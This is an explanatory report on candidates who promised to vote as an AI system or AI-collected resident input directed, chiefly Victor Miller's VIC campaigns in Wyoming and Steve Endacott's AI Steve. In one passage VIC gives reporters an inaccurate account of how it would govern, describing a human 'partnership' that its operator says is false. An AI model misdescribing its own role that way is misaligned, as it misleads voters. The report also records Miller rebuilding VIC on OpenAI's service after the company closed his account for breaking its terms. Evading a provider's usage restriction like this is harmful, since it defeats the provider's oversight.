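# AI-run political candidacies: who decides when a human holds the office and an AI gives the instructions

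## What is an AI-run candidacy?

An AI-run candidacy is a campaign in which a human runs for public office and promises that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will decide what they do in that office. A few candidates have made this promise since the late 2010s, in races from city councils to national parliaments.

For example, a city council might be voting on whether to let shops open on a residential block. One member pastes the planning report, the minutes of the public hearing and forty emails from residents into a chatbot and asks how to vote. The chatbot's answer is yes. The member raises a hand, and the clerk records a vote in favour under the member's name.

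A real campaign has offered voters the arrangement in this invented scene. Local radio station KGAB reported that Landon Miller, a 19-year-old who says he "doesn't care about politics", would run for city council in Cheyenne, Wyoming's capital, in 2026 and hand the seat to an AI system called VIC.

An AI-run candidacy involves three roles. The office-holder is the person whom voters elect, who casts votes or signs documents, and whom voters or a court can remove. The operator sets up the AI system, writes its instructions, chooses its documents and puts questions to it. The model provider is the company that trains or hosts the underlying AI model and can change or withdraw it. One person can fill two of these roles. Victor Miller built VIC and ran for mayor of Cheyenne with it in 2024, so he would have been both office-holder and operator if he had won. He called himself a "meat avatar"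 and, according to Nover's *Introducing VIC, your AI mayor*, a "meat puppet". The more ordinary word is figurehead, meaning an office-holder who carries out decisions that someone or something else has made. An override is an office-holder's refusal to follow the AI's instruction.

### Four arrangements under one name

Newspapers use "AI politician" for at least four different arrangements, and most of the confusion about the subject comes from mixing them up.

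In the simplest AI-run candidacies, the AI's output settles how the human officeholder votes. For example, Miller told Wolfson (2024), in *Meet VIC, Wyoming’s First AI Candidate Running For Cheyenne Mayor*, that he would feed VIC the relevant material on each issue and let it do all of the voting.

A candidate can also promise to let residents decide through an online platform, with an AI to collect, sort or summarise what they want. Steve Endacott offered this to voters in Brighton Pavilion when he stood in a British general election under the name AI Steve. According to Desmarais in *Steve for PM?*, residents would propose policies in conversation with the AI, and volunteers would score each proposal from one to ten. Proposals with more than 50 per cent support would enter the policy platform, and Endacott would vote in Parliament based on that feedback.

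The two promises differ in how much they depend on the AI. Without it, Miller would have no decision to carry out, whereas Endacott would still have constituents with opinions that a clerk could count in a spreadsheet. The distinction is less clear when software condenses two hundred comments into one proposal, because the software has then already shaped what people get to score. It is less clear still if the AI predicts opinions as well as collecting them. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studies "digital twins", AI agents that estimate what a particular citizen would prefer on proposals that the citizen has never seen. Each citizen has a separate agent in that design, which *One Person, One Bot* (2025) contrasts with a single AI representative that is supposed to listen to everyone.

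Other campaigns use AI as a persona or a party emblem, while humans write the programme and would take the decisions. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) records that Takahiro Anno, an independent candidate for governor of Tokyo, had an AI avatar that answered 8,600 questions from voters. He came fifth of 56 candidates. Denmark's Synthetic Party used AI as an emblem, with a chatbot as its nominal leader. Campaign posters don't reliably show which arrangement a candidate is offering. Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor in a Tokyo suburb using the image of a female robot, and *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?* (2022), a German essay on AI ethics, points out that a man with a political agenda stood behind it. But Matsuda also said that he would let the AI take the important decisions, which makes his candidacy similar to Miller's.

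Finally, a government can appoint an AI system to a post. In 2025, Albania's government presented a system called Diella as a minister for public procurement. Voters did not choose Diella, and no elected official had campaigned on a promise to obey it.

The promises of Miller and Endacott are central to this subject. Each man asked voters to elect him after saying that someone or something else would decide how he voted in office. A persona is different because the politician still makes the decisions, as is an appointment, since it doesn't involve voters.

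### How a language model arrives at a yes

VIC ran on ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, an AI system that answers written requests by producing text. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word fragment in passages from a huge collection of writing, and each time its internal numbers are adjusted slightly towards the right answer. Developers then train it further to follow requests and give answers that people rate as useful. To answer a question, the model produces one fragment, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Current models can take in hundreds of pages at once, search the web and run programs, but their output still depends on the text they are processing.

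The text given to the model begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions on what role to play and how to behave. The documents come next, followed by the question. A user who sees only the question and the answer cannot know what the system prompt and documents contained. The same input can also produce different outputs, because most chatbots pick each fragment of text partly at random from the likely ones. A model can print reasons for its answer, but the same process generates those reasons, and they may or may not describe what led to the answer.

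In Wyoming Public Media's *Wyoming man seeks to make artificial intelligence the mayor of Cheyenne* (2024), Miller said he told VIC that it was running for mayor of Cheyenne and should try to be funny, look at things with a critical eye and avoid being "wishy-washy" once it voted. Wolfson adds that VIC was to be sceptical of lofty proposals and never change its votes. Most of this system prompt reads like ordinary advice on manners, but scepticism towards lofty proposals is a political disposition that would bear on every large spending plan before the council.

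Miller thought the model could resist this sort of influence. He said he had tried to plant biases in it and that its "intellectual power" had shielded it. He was informally testing his own product, and there is no record of what he tried. A controlled experiment suggests otherwise, but it relies on an old distinction about what a representative is for.

### Delegate and trustee

A delegate votes as constituents instruct, while a trustee votes by their own judgement of constituents' interests. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* in November 1774, after a fellow member for the city had endorsed binding instructions from voters. Burke granted that constituents' wishes should carry great weight, but he said a representative owes them not only effort but also judgement, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your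 opinion".

Burke held that government is a matter of reason. If it were only a matter of will, he accepted, the voters' will ought to win. But he asked what sort of reasoning it could be "in which one set of men deliberate, and another decide", and where the people who reach the conclusion are perhaps three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments.

Endacott's promise is close to what Burke's colleague wanted, with better technology. Miller's is stranger, because the human gives up judgement, as a delegate does, but to a machine instead of the voters, and the machine then decides as a trustee would. Miller's plan partly answers Burke's complaint about distance, because he also meant to feed VIC the discussions from long meetings, so whatever reached the conclusion would have received the arguments. It is harder to see how a colleague could change such a member's mind in the chamber,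 since somebody would have to type in the new argument and VIC had instructions never to change a vote.

The political theorist Pitkin (1967) argues in *The Concept of Representation* that Burke treated constituents' interests as having "an objective, impersonal, unattached reality". If interests are like that, finding them is a kind of research, and a system that reads everything might do it better than a councillor. Miller hoped for much the same from what he called "the raw analysis of data". But when a reporter asked how VIC would decide whether to accept federal money for a passenger train, he suggested that an AI in office might want "human input" to reflect the town's political leanings, which would make it more like a delegate.

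Pitkin wanted to preserve both demands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she thought representatives should be free to act on their own understanding of people's interests, and constituents should be free to judge them for it, especially by the reasons they give when they go against people's wishes. The entry also notes that she never properly specified how to identify those interests.

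With an AI, somebody has to choose between delegate and trustee in advance and write the choice down. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested how much the choice matters. They had a language model write biographies of one hundred imaginary Americans, and then had four models (two from OpenAI, two from Anthropic) vote on policies on behalf of each. In the delegate condition the model predicted how that person would vote. In the trustee condition it estimated how well off the person would be after a yes and after a no. One version asked for a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods and added the scores up like this:

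U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₅ is the score for the last five, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The vote is yes if U is higher for yes than for no.

Suppose a yes vote scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each later one, while a no vote scores 50 in every period. With α at 1, yes wins by 340 to 300. With α at 0.4, no wins by about 83 to 80. The operator can therefore change the vote by changing α, even if the voter, the policy and the model's estimates stay the same.

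Support for more immigration into the United States averaged 59 per cent across the imaginary voters in the delegate condition and 92 per cent in the trustee condition that favoured the long term. On contested issues, the trustee votes moved towards each model's default, the position it took when it had no voter to represent. Agreement with that default rose from 63 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o and from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet. On questions where experts largely agree, such as limits on carbon emissions, the trustee votes moved towards the experts' view, but the models' defaults already matched that view on every one of those questions. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models reasoned their way to the voters' interests or fell back on their own opinions.

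The test used invented voters and models that newer ones have since replaced, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight. The dependence on instructions matters more for a candidacy. Even if neither has an opinion about immigration, an operator who writes "vote as residents would" and one who writes "vote for what is best for residents" can get different votes from the same model.

### Why the person who answers is normally the person who decided

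Pitkin's standard relies on representatives who can give reasons, and so does the usual definition of accountability, which Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, set out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* in 2007. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum that is entitled to question the actor, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or, in some settings, a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, and the forum can pass judgement on it. The actor may also face consequences, either formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is merely handing out information.

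He also separates accountability from transparency. Miller offered to point a camera at his laptop so that the public could check that he did as VIC instructed, but this would not oblige anyone to justify a vote.

The definition concerns an actor's own conduct, and each part of it works best when the person answering to the forum made the choice. An ordinary council member who voted to let the shops open can explain what persuaded her. If asked whether she would have voted the same way had the traffic study been wrong, she can think about it and answer, even if the answer embarrasses her. The prospect of that questioning also affects her beforehand. Bovens observes that many officials anticipate a bad verdict and adjust their policies to avoid it.

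When the member follows the chatbot's instructions, she can read out the reasons it printed, but she did not weigh them. To answer the question about the traffic study, she would have to ask the chatbot again, and it might give a different answer. Voters can remove her at the next election, but that would leave the chatbot unchanged. This is an accountability gap, meaning that no one the public can question and sanction made the decision in a meaningful sense.

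Governments already accept some separation between who makes a decision and who answers for it. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", where so many people have worked on a policy that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for it. One common remedy is to make the person at the top answer for everyone below, so a minister takes the blame in parliament for a civil servant's decision. The minister can then demand an explanation from the department and impose consequences, so the person who made the decision eventually has to answer for it. An office-holder who has promised never to override the AI has promised not to use that kind of authority. There may be an operator to question about the instructions and the documents, unless the office-holder is also the operator. Bovens also describes a stricter approach that judges each individual by their actual contribution, under which the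 office-holder would have to answer at least for choosing to obey.

When an office-holder votes as an AI instructs, it is unclear who decides, who is accountable if the decision turns out badly, and what voters are getting. The office-holder, the operator, the model provider and perhaps the residents have all helped shape the AI's answer. Candidates usually promise a policy, and voters can check later whether they got it. An AI-run candidacy promises a procedure that will produce policies after the election. "If you're voting for VIC, you're voting for Victor Miller," Miller told Wolfson, and he asked people to trust him on the rest.

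## What happened when Wyoming candidates promised to hand every decision to a chatbot?

Victor Miller came to politics through a dispute over public records. He worked for the library in Cheyenne, on the grounds crew and helping patrons with computers. When he asked the city for records anonymously, the city attorney, Stefanie Boster, told him he had to give his name. Miller went to the state ombudsman, Charlotte Martinez, who agreed that no Wyoming law forbids anonymous requests. Wolfson reports that the city eventually gave Miller the records but called this an exception and would not commit to changing its practice. According to Miller, Boster never justified her decision. This account is largely Miller's. Wolfson does not quote Boster, and discloses that Miller's father writes a column for the same outlet, Cowboy State Daily.

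Miller thought a machine would do better. ChatGPT had impressed him a few years earlier by improving his résumé, and he came to believe that software could learn the law and apply it without human error. "He knows everything," he said of VIC. The records dispute suits this idea unusually well because the answer was in an existing law, but mayors also face many questions that no statute answers.

### How Miller planned to use VIC

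Miller filed to run for mayor on 31 May 2024 on behalf of VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen. He told Wolfson that he would give VIC hundreds of pages of supporting documents and the discussions from meetings, and would keep residents' emails in its data for when a related question came up.

Miller ran the campaign much as he planned to govern. When a journalist sent a question, he pasted it into the chatbot, VIC, and sent back the answer. In person, he wore a speaker around his neck that picked up what people said, and VIC answered aloud in a man's voice, with "uhhs" and pauses. *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024) includes a photograph of Miller wearing the device at a campaign event in Cheyenne.

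Voters could not rely on VIC to explain how it would govern. When Wolfson asked about the lack of a human touch, VIC described a "partnership" in which a team led by Miller, its operator, would keep people involved in every decision. Miller said the chatbot was "humble bragging" and that it would make all the decisions itself, with no team effort.

VIC's replies to Wolfson included the claim that it could take in vast amounts of data without prior bias or prejudice. But Miller, a libertarian, later told Thier that VIC was a mainstream OpenAI model, that research tends to find such models leaning a little to the left, and that he would call its politics "pragmatic and centrist". He also said that he would have no more influence over VIC than any other resident of Cheyenne, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that he wrote its instructions and planned to choose its reading.

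VIC's platform consisted mostly of headings such as "efficiency and innovation" and "sustainable growth", with few positions on particular issues. Some of this vagueness follows from the promise to let VIC make every decision. If VIC was going to decide each question from documents that nobody had written yet, Miller could not honestly tell voters in advance how it would decide.

Miller criticized how politicians decide now. He said that council members get only the gist of what they vote on, and that the people who talk to them sway the result. VIC, he said, would work from the full documents and have no personal agenda. Thier asked why he didn't run himself, since he and VIC seemed to want similar things. Miller answered that he was just as much part of the problem. His answer is consistent with his criticism, because if the trouble with politicians is that they are human, electing a better-informed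 human will not fix it.

Patrick Collins, the mayor whom Miller was trying to unseat, agreed that a mayor should use every available tool, including AI. But he told Wolfson that some questions need more than data, and gave the example of a parking garage in downtown Cheyenne. Some people thought the garage was unsafe at night. The data didn't show this, but the city was installing emergency call boxes so that people would feel safe using it.

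A chatbot that had read residents' emails about the garage might well have recommended the call boxes too, so the example is weaker than it looks. Collins's other point is harder to answer. He said the city government was full of infighting when he took over, and that he gradually calmed it by dealing with people face to face. Under Miller's arrangement, the human officeholder could listen to colleagues but could not agree to anything.

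### The fight over the name on the ballot

Cheyenne's city clerk, Kristina Jones, certified Miller's application, and the city's list of candidates showed the name "VIC". Someone then complained to Chuck Gray, Wyoming's secretary of state and its top election official. Gray told Thier that the complaint hadn't come from another mayoral candidate but did not say who had made it.

Gray wrote to Jones on 10 June, as Wolfson (2024), in *Chuck Gray Wants To Shut Down Wyoming’s First AI Candidate*, reported. In Wyoming the municipal clerk certifies candidates for city office, so Gray could not remove VIC himself, but he argued that his office had to make sure that clerks applied the election code uniformly. His letter made two arguments:

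- **Eligibility.** Only a "qualified elector" can run, which means a real person who is at least 18 and a United States citizen. Gray accepted that Miller met this test. VIC did not, and so "an AI bot cannot run for office".
- **The name.** Even if Miller was the candidate, putting "VIC" on the application in place of his full name might itself break state law.

The first argument treats VIC as the candidate, and the second treats Miller as the candidate. Gray didn't have to choose between them, because either one would keep "VIC" off the ballot. But the difference matters a great deal to whether Miller could keep his promise in office. If he is the candidate, the odd name is only a paperwork problem, whereas an AI candidate would be ineligible.

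Miller used both descriptions too. He said he was filling out the form on VIC's behalf and supplying the human qualities VIC needed to be eligible. He said he would happily add his surname if Gray wanted it, and pointed out that Collins had left his middle name off his filing. He accused Gray of meddling in a local race and said he had studied the form closely before completing it. Brad Lund, a lawyer in the county attorney's office who was helping to investigate, confirmed that the case also raised the question of whether one person can file for office on behalf of another.

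On 5 July, Debra Lee, the clerk of Laramie County, which includes Cheyenne, announced that Miller was on the ballot under his own name and that no AI candidate was running (Laramie County, *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller*, 2024). Wyoming law may allow a ballot to carry the name by which a candidate is "generally known", but the county held that Miller was not generally known as VIC. It added that VIC was not a registered voter and that printing its name would confuse people.

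The county said the application listed Victor Miller, whereas Gray had written that Miller submitted "VIC". Both could be right if Miller gave his own name as the applicant's and VIC as the name for the ballot.

Lee's best evidence came from Miller's own publicity. She noted that he had consistently told the media he was a "meat avatar", separate from the program he called VIC. Presenting VIC as his nickname would have given him a better claim to the name, but he would have had to give up the point of the campaign, which was that the machine would be in charge.

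The county took no action against Miller over the promise itself. By July he had told journalists around the world that he would do whatever VIC decided, and he stayed on the ballot.

### OpenAI closes the account

In June, while the county was still considering the name, OpenAI cut off Miller's access to VIC by closing the ChatGPT account that ran it. A spokesperson said Miller had broken the company's terms of use because ChatGPT is not meant for political campaigning.

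Miller had said that if this happened he would switch to Llama 3, a Meta model that people could download and run on their own computers, without an account that a company could close. He didn't need to. According to Thier, he quickly built "VIC 2.0" on OpenAI's service, and it worked the same way as the first version. He joked that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not yet found him.

The rule was weak in practice, since a single library employee got around it during a campaign that newspapers were covering. Miller's promise also depended on a company that had made no commitment to anyone in Cheyenne. This report later discusses what that dependence means for control of an office, along with other ways a provider can shape a decision.

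OpenAI cited a rule against campaigning, which would not obviously stop a mayor who had already won from asking ChatGPT how to run the city. Miller lost, so nobody found out whether the company would have objected to that too.

### 327 votes

Cheyenne held its mayoral primary on 20 August 2024. Miller came fourth of six candidates with 327 votes, about 3 per cent of the 11,036 total that Thier gives. Collins received 6,286 and advanced to the November general election with the runner-up, Rick Coppinger.

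Miller took some comfort from the result, because he had few friends and relatives, so most of the 327 people who voted for him had to be strangers. Gray thought that "the AI bot message did not resonate with voters". Both were reading a lot into a small number. The ballot said "Victor Miller" and mentioned neither VIC nor AI, so some people may have voted for him without knowing about the promise, and others who wanted an AI mayor may not have recognised his name. Some may have just been tired of the incumbent. A well-publicised promise to obey a chatbot did not bring in many votes, and we can't tell from the result how many of those votes were for the chatbot.

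Gray told Thier he was pursuing the matter because the candidacy was "unprecedented and very disturbing" and "our laws have to mean something". Miller replied that none of it was necessary and that the investigation showed the downsides of having humans in positions of state power.

### A custom system replaces the chatbot

Miller conceded and announced a new organisation in the same statement. Thier and Fox News give its name as the Rational Governance Alliance, although a later radio report has "Governing" in place of "Governance". Its aim was to let AI take full responsibility for the decisions of public offices, with humans as "the legal and physical intermediaries required by current systems". "Intermediaries" is a politer term for "meat avatars", and the phrase "required by current systems" suggests that Miller saw the human as a temporary legal necessity. He had already told Wolfson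 that he hoped AI candidates would one day run campaigns without a human assistant.

He then stepped back from elections to work on the alliance. He also worked on a custom-made AI for government during this period, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026). The report doesn't explain what the system was or whether it still relied on another company's model. A developer can build a "custom" system by training a new model, adjusting one that somebody else has released, or writing new instructions for a commercial one. Only the first two would have made it much harder for a company like OpenAI to shut VIC down again.

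The VIC of June 2024, its replacement later that summer and the system Miller offered in 2026 shared a name but were separate pieces of software. He built at least the last one differently from the first, so a voter who had liked VIC's answers in 2024 had no particular reason to expect the same ones two years later.

### "Victor" for the United States Senate

On 19 May 2026 Victor Miller announced that he would run for the United States Senate and his nephew Landon for Cheyenne City Council, and that both would hand their decisions to VIC. Miller's aims had grown since the records dispute. In an email published in KOWB's *Artificial Intelligence Run For Wyoming U.S. Senate Seat Rejected*, he wrote that the campaign was about "replacing politicians. All of them, including the president." He warned that another world war would come if people did nothing.

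To get on the Senate ballot, Miller first had to enter the Republican primary, in which voters choose the party's candidate. This time he applied to Gray's office, which handles statewide races, instead of to a city clerk. He paid the $768 fee and gave his name only as "Victor".

Reports disagree about the name Miller wanted on the ballot. Wyoming Public Media's *Judge denies Wyoming AI candidate* reports that he tried to run a bot as "Vic". Miller's later court complaint is better evidence, because he was describing his own form. McFarland (2026), in *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot*, quotes him objecting that Gray wanted the ballot to read "Victor Miller" instead of "Victor". Ballot Access News also gives the name as "Victor".

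Gray's office rejected the application because it didn't meet the state's rules on ballot names, according to *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (Wyoming Secretary of State's Office, 2026). After consulting the Wyoming attorney general, the office asked Miller to resubmit it in a form that followed the rules and to clarify that he was a qualified elector and not an AI bot. He never did, and the office refunded his fee.

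Miller had a reasonable argument about the name. State law lets a candidate use the name "by which he is generally known", and he said that people knew him as Victor. No other Victor was in the race, so voters were unlikely to confuse him with anyone. Newspapers had called him "Victor Miller" in 2024, but he attributed this to the journalistic convention of giving a full name at first mention. However, he had also used the full name himself, which weakens his argument. His 2024 concession statement, as Fox News printed it, opened with "Today, I, Victor Miller, concede the Cheyenne mayoral race."

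Miller objected to the second request because, as far as he knew, Gray's office had asked no other candidate in the 2026 primaries to confirm in writing that they were a person or a qualified elector. Gray had also acknowledged in his June 2024 letter that Miller was a registered voter and a qualified elector, so it is unclear what more he needed to find out.

On the other hand, the confirmation would have taken Miller a minute to write, and he had done a lot to cause the confusion that Gray said he wanted to prevent. In their publicity, the Millers spoke of handing places on the ballot to VIC. Even after the rejection, Miller told Wyoming Public Media that "AI is on the ballot". Gray took this language literally. He said that a candidate "must be a human being, NOT an AI bot", and that he would not tolerate "a mockery of our electoral system". Miller replied that Gray was the one making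 a mockery of it.

### What the federal court decided

Miller sued Gray in the federal district court for Wyoming (*Miller v. Gray*, number 2:26-cv-172). Ballot Access News gives the filing date as 28 May, while McFarland, writing on 4 June, says Miller filed on "Monday", which would be 1 June. The earlier date must be right for the original suit, because Judge Alan B. Johnson issued his first order on 29 May. Miller amended his complaint after that order, so McFarland was probably describing the amended version.

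The Wyoming Secretary of State's Office (2026) announced in *Secretary of State's Office Excited About Start of 2026 Election Cycle* that candidates could file from 14 May until 5 p.m. on 29 May. One day before the deadline, Miller therefore asked a court for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that a judge can grant before hearing the full case. Johnson refused on the last day of filing.

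According to Gray's office's summary of the order, Johnson found that Miller was unlikely to succeed on the merits and that the rejection had not caused him irreparable harm. The first finding is a prediction of how the case would end, which judges have to make quickly and on limited evidence. It was not a final ruling on any of Miller's claims.

The version of the complaint that McFarland describes contained eleven claims. Three relied on the First and Fourteenth Amendments to the United States Constitution and six on Wyoming's constitution. The other two were that the state had failed to weigh its interests properly before interfering with access to the ballot, and that Gray's office had exceeded its role. Two of the claims carry most of the argument:

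- **Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express things against their will. Miller argued that a candidate's ballot name is political expression, so Gray could not force him to add his surname.
- **Equal protection.** The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to treat people in similar positions alike. Miller argued that Gray had singled him out by asking him alone to confirm that he was a person.

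According to McFarland's list of the eleven claims, Miller did not ask Johnson to decide whether a senator may vote as an AI instructs. But he spoke about the case as if he had asked something close to that, telling Wyoming Public Media that Gray could not keep a candidate off the ballot because of his views, and that this was the question before the court. Yet in the complaint he had argued that Gray rejected him "solely" over the name "Victor". The two positions are consistent only if the name was a pretext and the real objection was to VIC. The equal-protection claim allows that reading, because the request to confirm that he was human makes little sense apart from the AI campaign.

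Gray's publicity also confused the issue. His office announced in a headline that he had denied AI a place on the ballot, but the reason it gave in the text was a failure to comply with the rules on names. On those grounds, Miller could have entered the race by writing his full name and confirming that he was eligible to vote, while still promising to obey VIC.

The primary took place on 18 August without Miller, who is not among the five Republican Senate candidates listed in the official results from Albany County (2026). On 22 September Johnson dismissed the case without prejudice, so Miller can sue again. Wyoming Public Media's report does not give the judge's grounds. The primary had taken place five weeks earlier, so an order to put Miller on its ballot would have had no effect.

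The case therefore did not settle whether an AI-run candidacy is legal. Johnson declined to make Gray list a candidate as "Victor" at short notice, and later ended the suit in a way that normally leaves the merits open. A later section covers the separate body of law on whether an elected person may follow an AI's instructions.

### Landon Miller's run for city council

Landon Miller had an easier time with the forms. He filed for the Ward 1 seat on Cheyenne City Council under his full name, and the city clerk listed him as one of nine candidates. He made the same promise as his uncle. According to the news release that KGAB quotes, he was "ceding his place on the ballot to VIC". The release also compared him with Jackie Robinson, Rosa Parks and the Wright brothers.

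KGAB called the plan legally dubious, citing the city's requirement that a council candidate be a registered voter and at least 18. But Landon was 19 and the requirement concerns who may run, so it gave no reason to exclude him. His case is the closest we have to a test of what kept Victor off the Senate ballot. A candidate who filed under an ordinary name could promise to obey the same AI in the same year and still appear on the city's list. The comparison is imperfect because a city clerk handled Landon's application while Gray handled Victor's, and Gray might also have asked Landon to confirm that he was human.

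Landon's candidacy also separated the officeholder from the person who built VIC. In 2024, Victor would have been both. If Landon had won and Victor had continued to run VIC, voters could have removed Landon at the next election, but Victor would have kept writing the instructions without having to face voters himself. Landon's lack of interest in politics would have made this more likely to matter, because he would have had little reason to question VIC's answers.

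Maren Kallas won the Ward 1 seat, according to Shortgo (2026), a website that summarised Mayor Collins's post-election update. With Landon's defeat, the Millers had run for three offices in two years and won none, so VIC has never decided a vote on Cheyenne's council or anywhere else.

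## How would an AI pass residents' wishes to an elected member?

Steve Endacott promised to vote as residents wanted, not as an AI decided, and Carlos Redondo made a similar promise in Colombia in 2026. Several thousand people rarely agree, so the member's vote depends a lot on how their opinions are turned into a single instruction.

### AI Steve, from a conversation to a vote in Parliament

Endacott, an entrepreneur, stood for the Conservatives in a 2022 local election in Rochdale, in the north of England, and received 487 votes. In The Independent's *Meet AI Steve*, he recalled that the party took him to coffee mornings with older people because they were the ones who voted. He concluded that politicians had lost touch with everyone else. He founded a party, Smarter UK, to fix this, but missed the deadline to register it before the general election of 4 July 2024, so he stood in Brighton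 Pavilion as an independent. He blamed the missed deadline on a technical error by the Electoral Commission.

His system had five steps:

1. A resident talks to AI Steve, an avatar on the campaign's website that replies in a copy of Endacott's voice. The campaign called residents who proposed policies this way "creators".
2. Software transcribes the conversations and groups them in a database of ideas.
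3. ChatGPT turns the grouped ideas into policies.
4. The volunteer scorers, called "validators", get the policies in a weekly email and mark each one from 1 to 10.
5. Policies that clear the 50 per cent threshold join the platform, and Endacott votes accordingly, in person.

The second and third steps come from EU Reporter's *World's first "AI MP" standing in UK General Election*, which reads like campaign material but describes the software in more detail than the news reports. It adds that validators would dictate how their member of parliament (MP) voted in "key" debates, so somebody would have to decide which debates were key. MPs also vote on amendments at short notice, and a weekly email could not cover those in time, so Endacott would sometimes have had to guess, abstain or use his own judgement.

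Much of the policy content was in place before residents contributed anything. The candidate profile that Valuetainment quotes credits Endacott with "many of the initial policy ideas", while EU Reporter credits the party's strategy team. In Brighton and Hove News' *Brighton Pavilion election profile Steve AI* (2024), the campaign proposed raising national insurance, a tax on earnings, from 8 to 12 per cent. It also called for water companies to return to public ownership and for an immediate ceasefire in Gaza. It is unclear whether validators had approved any of this. Someone who liked resident control but disliked the tax rise could not know whether the validators would keep the increase.

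Endacott also chaired Neural Voice, the company that powered the avatar, as Desmarais notes. According to EU Reporter, a Neural Voice character consults its owner's rules and database first, then falls back on general tools such as ChatGPT. So a resident who raised immigration was talking to a program that already contained Smarter UK's policy on it. When The Independent asked AI Steve about migrants crossing the Channel in small boats, it supported the government's efforts to discourage them and proposed a points system for professionals and a quota of visas for manual workers. A resident with firm views could argue with this, but one with half-formed views might well leave the conversation closer to Endacott's position, and the transcript would then count as the resident's input.

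Endacott described his role in two ways. The Independent reported that he would be "merely" a vessel for his AI alter ego, and he called himself "a bit of a numpty being told what to do". In the same interview he said the AI was a co-pilot and "we're not aiming to make decisions by computer". Valuetainment quotes him combining the two: "I'm the real politician going into Parliament, but I'm controlled by my co-pilot."

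The five steps fit the modest description better. AI Steve collected ideas and ChatGPT drafted policies, but the validators' scores settled which ones passed. Any instructions Endacott followed would have come mostly from the validators. He admitted to The Independent that he had chosen "AI Steve" as a provocative title to get attention, and it probably led many people to think he was offering what Miller offered.

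The Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, told Reuters that if the campaign won, the MP would be Endacott and not any AI version of him, according to Rappler's *No hallucination* (2024). Rappler says the ballot paper would carry the name "AI Steve", while Brighton and Hove News lists the candidate as "Steve AI". Either way, Brighton's voters saw a name that referred to the AI. A day after the British election, Laramie County refused to allow Miller such a name. The Green candidate, Siân Berry, won the Brighton seat, so Endacott never had to vote on anyone's instructions.

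Two days before the election, Craig Smith, a law lecturer at the University of Salford, published *Britain's first AI politician claims he will bring trust back to politics* (Smith, 2024). Despite its title, the article reports no conversation with the chatbot. Smith assessed the idea against five elements of trust in government that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development uses: integrity, responsiveness, reliability, openness and fairness. He accepted that the system could in theory give voters more direct control. AI Steve was also available at all hours, but Smith pointed out that this would let Endacott, who lived in Rochdale, avoid turning up in his constituency.

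Smith worried most about openness. He argued that a human MP can explain an unpopular vote, whereas voters might not be able to see how AI Steve had processed their proposals. This is a fair criticism of the second and third steps, where software sorts thousands of remarks and writes policies out of them. It applies less to the scoring, because anyone can check the arithmetic in a published list of scores. Smith also asked how residents would learn enough about each issue to instruct an MP well, and the campaign seems to have answered that they could ask AI Steve.

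The chatbot told Dazed that it was "centre-left", while Endacott described himself to The Independent as "very centrist". When The Independent asked whether anyone controlled how it would vote, the chatbot replied that local people's views would decide. These interviews show that the chatbot could discuss politics, but not whether it would report residents' opinions accurately. Checking that would require comparing what people told it with the resulting policies.

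The system doesn't cover all of an MP's work. Jim Cheek, a Brighton accountant, told Reuters that an MP has to speak up for constituents in Parliament. A commenter on the Brighton and Hove News profile thought Endacott had misunderstood the job, because a backbencher spends far more time voting and helping individual constituents than making policy.

### What counts as 50 per cent

The Independent wrote that the campaign would adopt policies "scoring more than 50 per cent". Desmarais wrote of more than 50 per cent support, and Smith thought that Endacott would act if more than half of participants voted for an action. These similar-sounding rules can give opposite results when policies are scored from 1 to 10.

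Suppose five validators score a plan to close a seafront road to cars, giving it 10, 10, 4, 4 and 4 out of 10. The average is 6.4, so the road closes if a policy must average more than 5. If more than half of the validators must be in favour, the road stays open, because only two of the five scored the plan above 5.

The two rules can also disagree in the other direction. Scores of 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1 average 4, so the plan fails under the averaging rule, even though 60 per cent of validators scored it above 5.

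Either rule is defensible. An average reflects how strongly people feel, so two residents who badly want a road closed can outweigh three who mildly object. A headcount gives every validator the same weight and is closer to what most people mean by majority support.

An average also rewards exaggeration. Suppose the two supporters honestly think the plan deserves a 6. Scores of 6, 6, 4, 4 and 4 average 4.8 and the plan fails, but if the supporters write 10 instead, it passes with 6.4. The opponents can then write 1 instead of 4, which brings the average down to 4.6 and defeats it again. Eventually everyone may learn to write only 1 or 10. If p is the share of validators who support a policy, the average is then:

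10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p

This is above 5 whenever p is greater than 4/9, or about 44 per cent. A policy that 45 per cent of validators support and 55 per cent oppose would therefore pass a "50 per cent" test. This happens because the midpoint between 1 and 10 is 5.5, not 5. Raising the threshold to 5.5 would fix the problem.

Two conflicting proposals can also both pass the threshold, because validators don't have to choose between them. If a plan for flats and a plan for a park on the same empty site had each averaged 7, both would have entered the platform, and Endacott would have had to choose one.

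### Gaitana IA in Colombia

Gaitana IA, a candidate with blue skin, a feathered costume and a synthetic voice, ran in Colombia's congressional election of 8 March 2026. It is named after an Indigenous leader who fought the Spanish conquest in the sixteenth century, and "IA" is the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence. Carlos Redondo, a mechatronics engineer from the Zenú people of northern Colombia, started the project. According to KienyKe's *Gaitana*, it began about two years before the election as a platform on which young people in community councils voted on how to spend local budgets.

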